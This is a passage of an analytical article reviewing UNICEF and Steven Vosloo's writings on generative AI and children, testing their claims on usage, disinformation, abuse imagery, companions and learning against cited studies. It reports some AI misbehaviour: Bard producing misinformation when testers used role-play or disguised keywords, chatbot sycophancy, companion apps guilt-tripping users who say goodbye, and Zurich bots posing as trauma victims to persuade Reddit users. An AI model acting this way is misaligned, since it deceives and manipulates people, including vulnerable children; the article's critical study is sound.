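# Steven Vosloo on the risks and opportunities of generative AI for children

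## The 2023 UNICEF brief and Vosloo's article for the World Economic Forum

Steven Vosloo is a digital policy specialist at UNICEF Innocenti in Florence, the research office of the United Nations agency for children. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Steven Vosloo*, he leads its work on children and artificial intelligence (AI), online misinformation, the metaverse, digital literacy and equality. He previously worked in education technology, setting up the mobile learning programme at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and running mobile projects for the publisher Pearson in South Africa.

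Since 2023 Vosloo has written about what generative AI offers children and how it may harm them. Generative AI learns patterns from data and produces new text, images, sound or code. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language) that OpenAI released in November 2022.

UNICEF judges such technology by the Convention on the Rights of the Child (CRC), the 1989 UN treaty on the rights of people under 18, which every country but one has ratified. The treaty is older than the web, and UNICEF began to work out what it means for AI before ChatGPT existed. The first result was a draft of *Policy guidance on AI for children* (September 2020), which set out nine requirements for governments and companies. Its named authors are Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, Klara Pigmans of the organisation ALLAI, and Vosloo and Melanie Penagos of UNICEF. Almost 250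 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States took part in workshops for it. The draft mostly dealt with AI that ranks, recommends and decides, such as video feeds or systems that help to settle welfare claims. Generative AI raised new questions, and in 2023 UNICEF and Vosloo each published a short text about them.

### The brief and the article

UNICEF published its 2023 brief, *Generative AI*, without naming an individual author. Vosloo's article, *How will generative AI affect children?*, followed in August on the World Economic Forum's website, with a notice that the views were his alone. The two overlap heavily. Their closing paragraphs, which call for research, transparency and regulation, are identical, and the article ends by referring readers to the brief. Vosloo probably contributed to both, but only the article carries his name, and some of the differences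 between them matter.

The opportunities UNICEF named were personalised tutoring, new tools for play and creative work, better access to digital systems for disabled children, early detection of health and developmental problems, insights from medical data, and public services that can communicate in more languages and through speech or images as well as text. It grouped the risks into four categories. The first was persuasive disinformation and harmful and illegal content, and it included open questions about how humanlike chatbots affect children's development, education and privacy. The second was the shaping of children's behaviour and views, intended or not. The third was the disruption of work, which makes it less clear what schools should teach today, along with the poor conditions of the gig workers who label training data. The fourth was a deeper digital divide, in which some children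 bear more of the harm and get less of the benefit. Near the end, UNICEF added a sentence on AI-enabled warfare.

Vosloo covered fewer topics in the article and was a little less pessimistic. He moved the future of work from the risks to a group of outcomes that could be good or bad, and he left out the workers who label data, warfare and, more surprisingly, sexual abuse.

Much of this is foresight, and UNICEF presented it that way ("We don't presume to have the answers"). But three of the claims rest on polls, experiments or incidents that readers can check.

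### Adoption by children and by adults

UNICEF conceded that data on children's use of generative AI were limited, but said initial studies suggested that use was much higher among children than adults. The main evidence was a small American poll in which 58% of 12- to 18-year-olds had used ChatGPT, compared with 30% of parents. UNICEF also cited a survey in which people aged 18 to 29 reported more use than older people, though that comparison was only among adults.

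The poll came from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families. Its *We Need Rules and Ratings to Maximize the Potential of Generative AI* (2023) reports that the firm Impact Research questioned 300 students and 1,181 parents between 28 March and 9 April 2023. The margin of error was 5.7 percentage points for the students and 2.9 for the parents, so sampling error does not explain a gap of 28 points. The two groups are still hard to compare, because some of the parents had children as young as five, and the published method does not pair the students with the parents in the sample, although Vosloo wrote of the parents and "their" children. The 30% figure is also slightly uncertain, because Common Sense Media described it in one place as parents who had used ChatGPT and in another as parents who had used it or knew a lot about it.

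The two texts differ on secrecy. UNICEF wrote that many children reported hiding their use from parents or teachers. Vosloo wrote that the 58% "had done so and hid it from parents and teachers", which reads as if every young user kept it secret. The results in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Finds Parents Lag Behind Kids on AI and Want Rules* (2023) are narrower than either. Of the students, 38% had used ChatGPT for an assignment without their teacher's permission, or about two thirds of those who had used it at all. Half of the students had used it for school, while only 26% of parents knew that their own child had. But parents may not know about use that their children haven't hidden, and 48% of students said that their teachers mostly allowed ChatGPT. On these figures, UNICEF's "many" is defensible but Vosloo's sentence is not. He also dropped a qualifier in his opening lines, writing that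 children use generative AI daily when UNICEF had written that some children do.

Evidence against the broader claim, that children outpace adults in general, was published in July 2023, the month before Vosloo's article. In *More Teachers Are Embracing ChatGPT. Students?*, Prothero (2023) reported on a second poll by the same firm, conducted for the Walton Family Foundation in late June and early July. Half of the students aged 12 to 18 had never used ChatGPT, and a quarter used it at least once a week, compared with 40% of teachers. School holidays may have lowered the students' figure, but parents are a poor stand-in for all adults, because people with a use for the tool at work took it up quickly.

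UNICEF has since gathered much better data. Its June 2026 brief, *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, uses household surveys that UNICEF ran with the polling company Ipsos in Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. In each country, interviewers questioned nationally representative samples of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers. Surveying the children's own parents removes the main weakness of the 2023 poll. On average, 38% of the children had used AI at least once, compared with 12% of the parents. The share of children ranged from 18% to 50% across the countries. It was 33% among those aged 12 to 14 and 44% among those aged 15 to 17, with almost no difference between girls and boys.

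UNICEF scaled this up to the populations of the ten countries and estimated that they had at least 20 million child users. The estimate includes any child who had tried AI even once, and it does not measure children's use worldwide. The surveys behind it ended in early 2025. For comparison, UNICEF cites later surveys in which 64% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots and about seven in ten European children reported using some form of generative AI. Among the child users in the ten countries, 60% had used AI for homework and 47% to find information. Smaller shares had made or edited images or videos (30%), translated text (24%) or sought advice about something that worried them (11%). In the countries with the fewest users, many children did not know what AI was.

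Children in these countries use AI more than their parents, by a factor of about three, and the finding no longer depends on 300 American students. It does not independently confirm Vosloo's claims, because he is one of the brief's three named drafters. It also does not show how children compare with adults other than their parents, or how many children use AI every day.

### Disinformation

UNICEF and Vosloo both put disinformation first among the risks. They wrote that generative AI can instantly produce false text that readers cannot tell from human writing and that persuades them better. UNICEF wrote more specifically that such text is more persuasive "in swaying people's opinion".

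*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* by Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, published in June 2023, fits this wording best. The three researchers had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, write tweets on eleven subjects that attract false claims, among them vaccines, climate change and homeopathy for cancer. They also collected tweets by real users on the same subjects, and chose 220 tweets from the two sets, half of them true and half false, half written by people and half by GPT-3. In an online quiz, 697 people, most of them from English-speaking countries, judged whether each tweet in a selection was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

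Respondents did no better than chance at telling whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet, and they tended to assume that a person had. "Indistinguishable" is therefore justified, at least for short texts, even with a model that was already dated in 2023. The evidence for "more persuasive" is weaker. Respondents recognised 92% of the human falsehoods as false and 89% of GPT-3's, a difference that the researchers themselves call small. Spitale and colleagues also did not measure opinions before and after, so their results don't show whether the false tweets changed anyone's mind. They found a larger effect for accurate health information, which neither UNICEF nor Vosloo mentioned. Respondents recognised true tweets as true 84% of the time when GPT-3 had written them, but only 72% of the time when people had.

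In a webinar held by the organisation Children and Screens in December 2023, Vosloo explained that he used the word persuasive "because increasingly it's impossible to tell" whether a person or an AI had made a text or an image. His explanation suggests how the claim came to mix up persuasiveness with the difficulty of telling AI content from human content. The experiment supports only the part about telling them apart.

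Both texts draw on Nightingale and Farid's *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022) when discussing images. The researchers took 400 faces from a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs in which one makes images and the other tries to detect the fakes until it no longer can. They matched these with 400 photographs of real people of similar age, race, gender and appearance. In the first experiment, 315 paid respondents labelled faces as real or synthetic and were right 48.2% of the time. A second group of 219 received training and feedback and was right 59% of the time. A third group of 223 rated faces for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The synthetic faces scored 7.7% higher on average, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. The researchers suggest that this is because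 synthetic faces lie close to the average face, which people tend to trust.

Vosloo wrote that such images are "impossible to tell apart" from real faces. That is fair for untrained viewers. Trained viewers did better than chance, but not by enough to be reassuring. The experiment showed still portraits without any message, so it did not test whether viewers who find a face trustworthy would also believe what an account using it posts.

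UNICEF added a third piece of evidence, which Vosloo left out of the article. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had tested Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 100 false and harmful narratives, and Bard produced misinformation without a disclaimer on 78 of them. The figure is right, but its meaning depends on how the test was done. According to the group's report, *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat*, the testers spent up to 15 minutes on each narrative looking for a prompt that worked. Bard usually refused or disagreed when asked a simple question, but it produced misinformation when they told it to play a character or disguised a keyword, for instance by spelling Covid as "C0V1D". The failures also varied by subject, from five of the ten narratives on vaccines to all ten on climate. The test is good evidence that a determined propagandist could get misinformation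 out of Bard, but poor evidence about what a child with a homework question would have seen.

None of the three reported results for children. The Bard test had no human audience, the face experiments used paid survey respondents, and Spitale and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements, with many participants between 42 and 76. UNICEF and Vosloo extended the findings to children by arguing that children's cognitive capacities are still developing, so they must be more vulnerable. That is hard to doubt for a seven-year-old, but the claim that a sixteen-year-old who has grown up among filters and generated pictures is more vulnerable than a sixty-year-old on Facebook is a guess that needs testing.

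Later work has strengthened the claim about realism. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, extended it from strangers' faces to faces the viewer already knows, which is a harder test and closer to how deepfakes do harm. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) examines whole campaigns rather than single tweets. It also reviews an experiment by Kreps and colleagues in which readers rated AI-written news at least as credible as human-written articles. This gives the persuasion claim some support, though readers can find an article credible without changing their opinions. For children, UNICEF has so far measured only concern. In its survey of ten countries, 32% of children were concerned about people using AI to spread false information,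 compared with 36% of their parents.

### Harmful and illegal content

UNICEF gave two examples of dangerous content that generative AI had already produced. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa advised a child to stick a coin in an electrical socket, and the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat gave inappropriate advice to reporters posing as children.

The Alexa story is true in outline, but generative AI had no part in it. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* dates it to December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. A ten-year-old girl asked for a challenge, and Alexa replied with "something I found on the web", which was to plug a phone charger halfway into the wall and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Her mother was in the room and nobody tried it. According to The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*, Alexa searched the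 web when it had no answer of its own, and here it read out a description of the stunt from a page warning people against it, but left out the warning. A chatbot that summarises web pages could make the same mistake, so the case is still worth knowing, but it does not show what UNICEF used it to show. The Snapchat case does, since that chatbot runs on generative AI, even if the "children" were adult journalists. Snap, the app's maker, later added tools to detect unsuitable language. Vosloo mentioned neither incident in the article.

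In the article, Vosloo also did not mention the most serious item in the brief, UNICEF's warning that people were using image generators to make photorealistic child sexual abuse material (CSAM). UNICEF explained that anyone could run the open-source models without safeguards, and that such models had learned from existing abuse images and from photographs of children on public social media accounts. It described the volume as "still relatively small" but said researchers predicted growth. It expected large numbers of synthetic images to take up police time and make real victims harder to identify and rescue. It also cited an FBI alert about sextortion, in which blackmailers turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones and threaten to spread them.

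In February 2026, UNICEF USA's *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes within the previous year. In some of those countries, the rate was one child in 25. Part of the explanation is that open-source image models now run on consumer hardware, whereas less than five years earlier most image models were proprietary and needed expertise and serious computing power. "Nudification" tools, which remove or alter the clothing in an existing photograph, need only a picture of the child.

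The estimate comes from the same research project as the survey of AI use, and UNICEF says it is based on nationally representative household surveys. In a sample of about 1,000, one in 25 is about 40 children, so the figure for any single country is rough. Children can't report deepfakes they don't know about, which pushes the estimate down. Some may also blame AI for a picture that somebody edited by hand, which would push it up. If the fieldwork ended in early 2025, as it did for the survey of AI use, the "past year" is roughly 2024, and the tools have improved since. Inter Press Service (2026) rounded the estimate up to "millions of children".

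In 2023 UNICEF called the amount of material "relatively small" without giving a figure, whereas the later surveys count children, so the 2026 estimate does not clearly refute it. No comparable survey exists from 2023, so nobody can compute a growth rate from the two. But UNICEF correctly predicted the direction of change and the route from ordinary photographs to sexual images. Of the three claims, later evidence supports this one most strongly, and it does not appear in Vosloo's article.

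In September 2026, UNICEF also estimated that 20 million children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries had suffered some form of technology-facilitated sexual exploitation or abuse in a single year, according to allAfrica's *1 in 5 Children Across 21 Countries Have Experienced Tech-Facilitated Sexual Exploitation* (2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20 million child users of AI, and it covers all such abuse, whether or not AI was involved. Less than 1% of the experiences had reached the authorities, so any impression of "volume" based on what the police see will greatly understate what happens to children.

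## Persuasive chatbots and AI companions: two articles from 2025

In 2023 UNICEF and Vosloo focused mostly on what generative AI produces, such as false tweets and abuse images. By 2025 Vosloo was more interested in how continued conversations with it affect children. He and Cecile Aptel, a colleague at UNICEF Innocenti, published *Beyond algorithms* (2025) on 23 May. In July he followed it with an interview about AI companions, which are chatbots designed to form and maintain relationships with their users. Both pieces end with proposals for regulators and companies. UNICEF has since published a policy brief on AI companions, *When AI becomes a friend* (2026).

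### The three signals

Vosloo and Aptel saw three signals of how AI might change childhood. Chatbots were spreading through apps that children already used, they were becoming more persuasive by personalizing their replies, and they were acquiring personalities and starting conversations themselves.

The article's main example of the spread of chatbots was Meta AI, which Meta was adding to Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Google had also announced that it would open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents agreed. UNICEF had made a similar point in 2023 about Snapchat, which gave an "AI friend" to 375 million daily users. The spread of chatbots is the least speculative part of the article, and later surveys confirm that many children now use them. But a chatbot inside WhatsApp also reaches children who never asked for one, so the number of children with access to it is a poor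 guide to how many confide in it.

The argument about personality starts with how companies train chatbots. Human reviewers compare answers and give higher scores to those with a certain amount of flattery. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of research on teenagers, that a model trained on these preferences learns to please. This leads to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. They cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with someone else.

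Vosloo and Aptel conflated personality with flattery, although a chatbot can have one without the other. One of their examples was Anthropic, which trains its model Claude to be curious, open-minded and thoughtful. A thoughtful chatbot might well disagree with its user more often. Their stronger examples were the companion apps, which send unprompted messages, pictures and voice notes and hold live audio and video calls. They expected general-purpose chatbots to start checking in on users and making personal suggestions too. They thought this could help children who lack steady guidance or struggle with social anxiety, but might also nudge a shy child into talking only to chatbots.

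Some companion apps also make it harder for users to end a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major apps, five of which answered a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or the fear of missing out. These tactics increased engagement in a general-population sample, but the auditors did not measure their effect among children.

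### The cycle of data and persuasion

Vosloo and Aptel's most interesting idea connects the signals in what they called a vicious cycle:

1. A chatbot flatters a child, who comes to like it and reveals interests, moods and fears.
2. The company keeps this information, often under an unclear policy and without letting the child opt out.
3. The chatbot uses the information to personalize its replies.
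4. The personalized replies persuade the child more effectively, also to reveal more, and the cycle starts again with better data.

They feared that companies or others would use the data for commercial exploitation, profiling or surveillance. They also feared that the chatbot would shape the child's beliefs and sense of identity, even if nobody intended it to.

None of the studies they cited followed a child through this cycle, so the links need separate evidence. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports an experiment on the first link. In it, 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, read two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored his or her ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote like a friend, saying it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The children more often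 preferred the friendly version, and they rated it as more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64 on a five-point scale) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83). Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the version that said it had no feelings. Because the children only read the conversations, the experiment shows that they trust a warm chatbot more, but not that they would tell it secrets.

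### Personalization and persuasion

Vosloo and Aptel tried hardest to prove the link from personalization to persuasion, and they relied on two studies. One was an unauthorized experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, who described it in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to answer posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

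The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the AI was given only the post. For a personalized reply, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already changed minds on the forum. In each case, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament.

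On the forum, a poster awards a "delta" to a comment convincing enough to make them reconsider, and the researchers measured persuasion as the share of comments that earned one. Personalized replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies in the forum's own style 9%. The human rate was about 3%, which is the basis for the article's "three to six times".

That comparison needs some care because the human baseline covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while each AI reply had already been chosen over 15 others. The researchers partly answered this objection by comparing the AI with individual users who commented often, and the personalized replies still ranked in the 99th percentile. They also dropped posts that were later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061 they had commented on. A delta is itself a modest sign of persuasion, since people can award one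 for a consideration they had overlooked, and it doesn't show what they believed a month later.

The larger problem is Vosloo and Aptel's claim that personalization made these bots particularly effective. The generic replies, which used no information about the person, did almost as well, and a difference of one percentage point is far too small to matter in a sample of this size. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Invented experience of that kind may have helped the bots, since it can move readers whether or not the reply is tailored to them.

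The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The forum's users had not consented to it, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that they permanently stopped using the data. The figures therefore come from a short draft that nobody can check against the data. Vosloo and Aptel, writing some weeks later, called the experiment unauthorized but did not mention that the figures could not be checked.

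They admitted that it had not involved children. The instructions for profiling users, which 404 Media printed, included no age group below 18. An AI only guessed the ages, so some users may have been under 18, but there are no results for them.

The article's other source was a controlled experiment published four days earlier. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions, such as school uniforms, for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, including age, gender, education and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than with a human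 opponent who lacked them. When GPT-4 did not have them, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Vosloo and Aptel reported this study correctly as it stood in May 2025. But in their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues acknowledged a calculation error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal facts. The difference was originally reported as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but after correction it is not (P = 0.07). Personalization may still have helped, since the best estimate remains a 49% increase in the odds, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The experiment also didn't test children, since *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, specifies that participants had to be at least 18.

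The debates also complicate the article's claim that people can now find it impossible to tell a bot from a person. No Reddit user voiced suspicion about the Zurich accounts, but participants in the debates knew they might face an AI, and about three in four of those who faced one recognized it.

A much larger experiment suggests that personalization matters less than Vosloo and Aptel thought. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Giving the models information about the participant increased the shift in opinion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and never by more than one point. Telling them to supply facts and evidence had a greater effect, raising the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive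 than a fixed 200-word message, and over a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, remained a month later. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also reports that two chatbots were more persuasive than people who earned money for persuading, but it did not measure lasting effects.

Chatbots do persuade people, so Vosloo and Aptel were right to take that seriously. But the cycle depends on personal data making chatbots much more persuasive, and the best evidence so far shows only a tiny gain. That evidence comes from conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, with models that knew participants' political attitudes and demographic details. A companion that has stored a teenager's fears for a year has much more personal information to use, and none of these experiments tested that. Hackenburg and colleagues also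 found that the methods that made the models more persuasive made their claims less accurate, which should worry parents more than personalization does.

### Samia Firmino's study of companion apps

Vosloo's second text, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (2025), is an interview with Samia Firmino, a digital innovation specialist, published on 9 July. The findings are hers and come from a year of research into more than 100 AI companions, 11 of which she analysed in depth for her thesis at the Geneva Graduate Institute, *AI friend?* (2024). The institute's library catalogued the thesis in November 2024, so she tested the apps at least eight months before the interview.

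Firmino found that children could easily get into many of these apps, including some with sexual role-play meant for adults. Most relied on self-declared ages, basic email sign-ups, or guest access, and several had no checks at all. A few combined a self-declared age with email verification, but she found no meaningful enforcement in even these.

She then told the apps that she was a child. Most of the replies raised serious safety concerns, and some contained sexual content. Others were incoherent. One chatbot asked for the user's age, adapted its answers and urged the user to report harmful behaviour, which shows that a companion app can respond properly to a child with technology that already existed in 2024.

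Her privacy findings support the second step of the cycle better than anything in the May article. The apps routinely collected photographs, voice notes, locations and details about health or sexual behaviour, while many advertised completely private and anonymous chats. Some companies treated users' sharing of sensitive data as consent to its use. Others admitted using it to train AI models or improve their advertising. None of the apps disclosed a data protection impact assessment or a child rights impact assessment, which are structured checks of how a product affects users' privacy and children's rights. According to Firmino, European data protection law requires the first and international child rights standards require the second. Her finding shows a lack of transparency, but companies may have carried out assessments without publishing them.

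She also reported that around 28% of the apps featured hyper-feminized characters for romantic or sexual interaction, while only about 1% offered male counterparts. These percentages must come from the wider survey, because one app in 11 would be 9%. Firmino worried that such characters teach boys to see women as endlessly available, and that users' biased behaviour then reinforces the bias in the systems. She did not measure effects on boys, but Digital Wellness Lab's 2026 survey, *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, provides some evidence of their interest: 46% of American boys saw chatbots as a potential friend, compared with 33% of girls.

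Firmino's tests of 11 apps prove that serious failures occurred and that age checks did not prevent them, but they don't show how often children meet such replies. The interview doesn't explain how she chose the apps or how many conversations she had with each, and a chatbot may answer the same message differently the next time. A failure also matters more in an app with millions of users than in one with a few thousand. Companies may have changed their products since. Later work confirms that the choice of product matters. Goldsmiths' *How do AI chatbots respond to children's emotional vulnerability?* describes tests in which some chatbots answered emotionally vulnerable questions from children much as a tool would, while others behaved like immersive companions.

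### Dependency and social development

Vosloo asked Firmino why she thought companions could create dependency and undermine normal social and emotional development. She answered that a companion offers unconditional acceptance, whereas real friends disagree, and children learn patience, negotiation and empathy from dealing with disagreement. Without this practice, she argued, they may become emotionally dependent or, over time, narcissistic. Researchers quoted in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) similarly describe teenagers' emotional encounters with friends, partners and family as the building blocks of later relationships.

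The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the companion replaces time with other people. A child who talks to a chatbot after an afternoon with friends has missed little. Researchers can't tell from testing apps whether children more often use companions instead of spending time with people or in addition to it.

Some teenagers lose control of their chatbot use. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) matches teenagers' own accounts to six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and a need for increasing use. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a later analysis of Reddit discussions, describes teenagers who replaced human company with chatbots and whose schoolwork suffered. But people often write such posts because they have a problem, so neither analysis can show how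 common dependency is.

Surveys reach more ordinary users. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about one in three American teenagers found talking to AI companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends. The American Institute for Boys and Men's own report on companions (AIBM, 2025) cites the same organization's 2025 research, which found that one in five spent at least as much time with companions as with friends. Kim and colleagues point out, though, that the definition of a companion behind such figures can include ChatGPT when a teenager uses it to chat about the day.

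Researchers have also linked chatbot companionship to loneliness, but usually by surveying people only once. A single survey can't show whether lonely teenagers turn to chatbots or chatbots make teenagers lonelier. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes this point about several studies, including one of Danish high-school students. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions. The review also criticizes the questionnaires, some of which may fail to distinguish emotional attachment to a chatbot from reliance on it as a tool.

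The most informative study of young people followed Chinese adolescents over time. Nagata and colleagues report that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The motives linking distress to dependence were escape and social connection. This supports the idea that unhappy teenagers seek out chatbots more than it supports the idea that chatbots make them unhappy. But it is only one study, and it measured anxiety and depression, not the social skills Firmino was worried about.

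Short experiments have also found less dependency than the warnings suggest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people felt no more dependent on AI after friendly chats than after writing a journal. These results count against the idea that companions quickly make everyone dependent, but they don't rule out harm to a 13-year-old who uses one for three years.

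Chatbots also have benefits, which the interview hardly mentions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that some students who used a chatbot built on GPT-3 felt supported and less lonely. Other research cited in the Reddit analyses suggests that companions help users rehearse difficult social situations and that younger teenagers often feel better after using Snapchat's chatbot. Even temporary relief has some value for a teenager with nobody to talk to.

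The children most attracted to friendly chatbots may also be the most at risk from them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, those who preferred the friendly style had weaker relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other style or liked both. Research on companion users in general is consistent with this. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who turn to companions for emotional support. Vosloo and Aptel's shy child is therefore a realistic user. Whether the chatbot keeps that child indoors or helps them prepare to talk to a classmate probably depends on the child and the product, and an average across all teenagers would hide the difference.

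## Learning and creativity with AI: two articles from 2025

Children turn to chatbots for homework much more often than for comfort, and learning came first among the benefits that UNICEF and Vosloo named in 2023. But UNICEF said only that AI could "potentially offer" help with learning, creative work and access for disabled children. Vosloo also called these benefits potential, though he was firmer about creativity, writing that making things with AI fosters it. Neither text described a study in which children learned more or made better work. UNICEF came closest when it mentioned a tutor that the online-lesson provider Khan Academy had built from a general-purpose chatbot, but the tutor's existence isn't evidence that anyone learned from it.

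The later evidence on creativity is mostly what children say about it. In *Skills for an AI world* (2026), Duncan and Vosloo quote a Brazilian 16-year-old who can now "express ideas that would otherwise be stuck inside of me". They add that creative uses are less common than looking things up. Enjoyment is a benefit in itself, but these consultations did not compare what children make with and without AI. The tools also serve some children worse than others. A 16-year-old in Kenya who wanted a picture of an African child got a picture of a white child.

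The case for accessibility is easier to make, because a blind pupil gains from an accurate spoken description of a diagram. UNICEF had worked on accessible digital textbooks for years but found them slow and expensive to produce, according to the World Economic Forum's 2023 article *Can AI transform learning for the world's most marginalized children?* In Uruguay, UNICEF is now piloting AI that adds narration, image captions and simplified text to such books. Duncan and Vosloo give no results from the pilot. The 2023 article also noted that a chatbot is little use to children who can't read yet, unless it understands speech in their language.

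### The third digital divide

Vosloo wrote about learning again on 10 June 2025 in a post on the website ICTworks, *Is Artificial Intelligence Exacerbating the Third Digital Divide in Educational Technology?* (Vosloo, 2025). He wrote it in his own name, described it as thinking out loud, and asked readers for research that might refute it.

His starting point was a 2023 commentary by Michael Trucano, a specialist in education technology, Brookings' *AI and the next digital divide in education*. Trucano distinguished three divides:

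1. The rich have technology and the poor do not.
2. Both have technology, but only the rich have the skills to use it well.
3. Both have technology, but only the rich also have people to help them use it, such as engaged parents, private tutors and trained teachers.

Trucano put a question mark after the third divide and admitted that it might sound far-fetched in 2023. His evidence came from the pandemic, when rich children often did better in remote learning than poor ones, even in countries where most children had devices and internet access at home. Research from countries as different as Ghana and Poland also found that the involvement of parents and tutors often mattered.

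Vosloo agreed with him about the third divide, but doubted that having money still ensures that students get guidance. He noted that students at leading American universities were using AI to write assignments and staff were using it to grade them. He asked what would happen in countries with huge classes and poorly supported teachers, where the temptation to use AI this way might be greater.

To show how little effort this takes, he played a student and had the AI built into WhatsApp do a short writing assignment, then played the teacher and had it grade the result. This took less than a minute, and the AI gave its own work an A. When he asked it to do the same in Zulu, it couldn't.

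The same system wrote and marked the text, so the A is not evidence of its quality. The trial does show that cheating now requires no skill and only a phone with an app that hundreds of millions of people already use, but one trial by an adult does not show how often pupils cheat. Because the AI failed in Zulu, a pupil who works in that language can't have it do the homework, but can't ask it to explain the homework either. An English-speaking pupil can do both.

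Vosloo concluded that pupils needed "adaptable systems" as well as helpful people. School systems would have to set new rules for teaching with AI and change how they assess pupils, and the third divide might also separate those that adapt quickly from those that don't. His examples were an American executive order promoting AI literacy and teacher training, and Chinese guidelines that promote AI education but bar primary pupils from using open-ended generators on their own.

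The amendment makes sense for assessment. If a phone can write an essay in a minute, an essay written at home no longer shows what a pupil knows, and individual parents or tutors can't solve that problem for a whole country. But Vosloo offered no evidence that the systems that adapt fastest teach best. A ministry can adapt quickly but badly, and both of his examples were new.

His gloomiest prediction was that countries with already low levels of education "will be hollowed out further" if children and teachers come to use AI uncritically and depend on it.

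### Gerlich's experiment

Five months later, Vosloo tried to support this worry with experimental evidence. *How AI can transform Africa's learning crisis into a development opportunity* (Vosloo, 2025) relies on a study of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School had published the study two weeks earlier as *From Offloading to Engagement* (Gerlich, 2025).

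Gerlich recruited 150 people, 50 each in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, ranging from secondary-school pupils to working professionals. Each wrote about the advantages and disadvantages of democracy three times: alone, with ChatGPT but no instructions, and with ChatGPT using a method called structured prompting. An answer written by ChatGPT alone served as a fourth condition.

In structured prompting, participants first worked out a rough answer of their own. They then asked ChatGPT only for facts, wrote their argument themselves, asked ChatGPT what they had missed, and revised. Facilitators watched their screens and stepped in if anyone asked ChatGPT to write the argument.

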